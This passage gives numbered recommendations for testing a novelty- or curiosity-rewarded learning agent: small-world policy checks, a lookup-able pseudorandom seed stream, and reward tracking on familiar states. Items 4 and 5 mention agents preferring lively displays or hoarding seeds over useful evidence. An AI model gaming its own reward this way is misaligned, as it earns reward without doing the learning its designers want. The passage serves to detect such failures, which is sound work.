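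4. Calculate the best policy in a few small worlds, including one with a permanent choice between useful evidence and a lively display. Use the discount factor and episode length planned for the real agent, because the alarm and the delayed fourth bit show that either can change the answer.

5. Include a pseudorandom stream with a seed that the agent can look up. If the agent would spend its time collecting seeds, the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable or give such data less weight.

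6. During training, keep measuring the reward for places the agent already knows well. The rising reward for the first image of *James Bond* was visible long before anyone needed to look at the agent's behaviour.

7. Test what the agent has learned separately from the reward it earned, for example by having its model predict the results of actions it didn't take. Include actions that were available only at the start, since an agent can predict everything it could still do and have missed the one observation that mattered.
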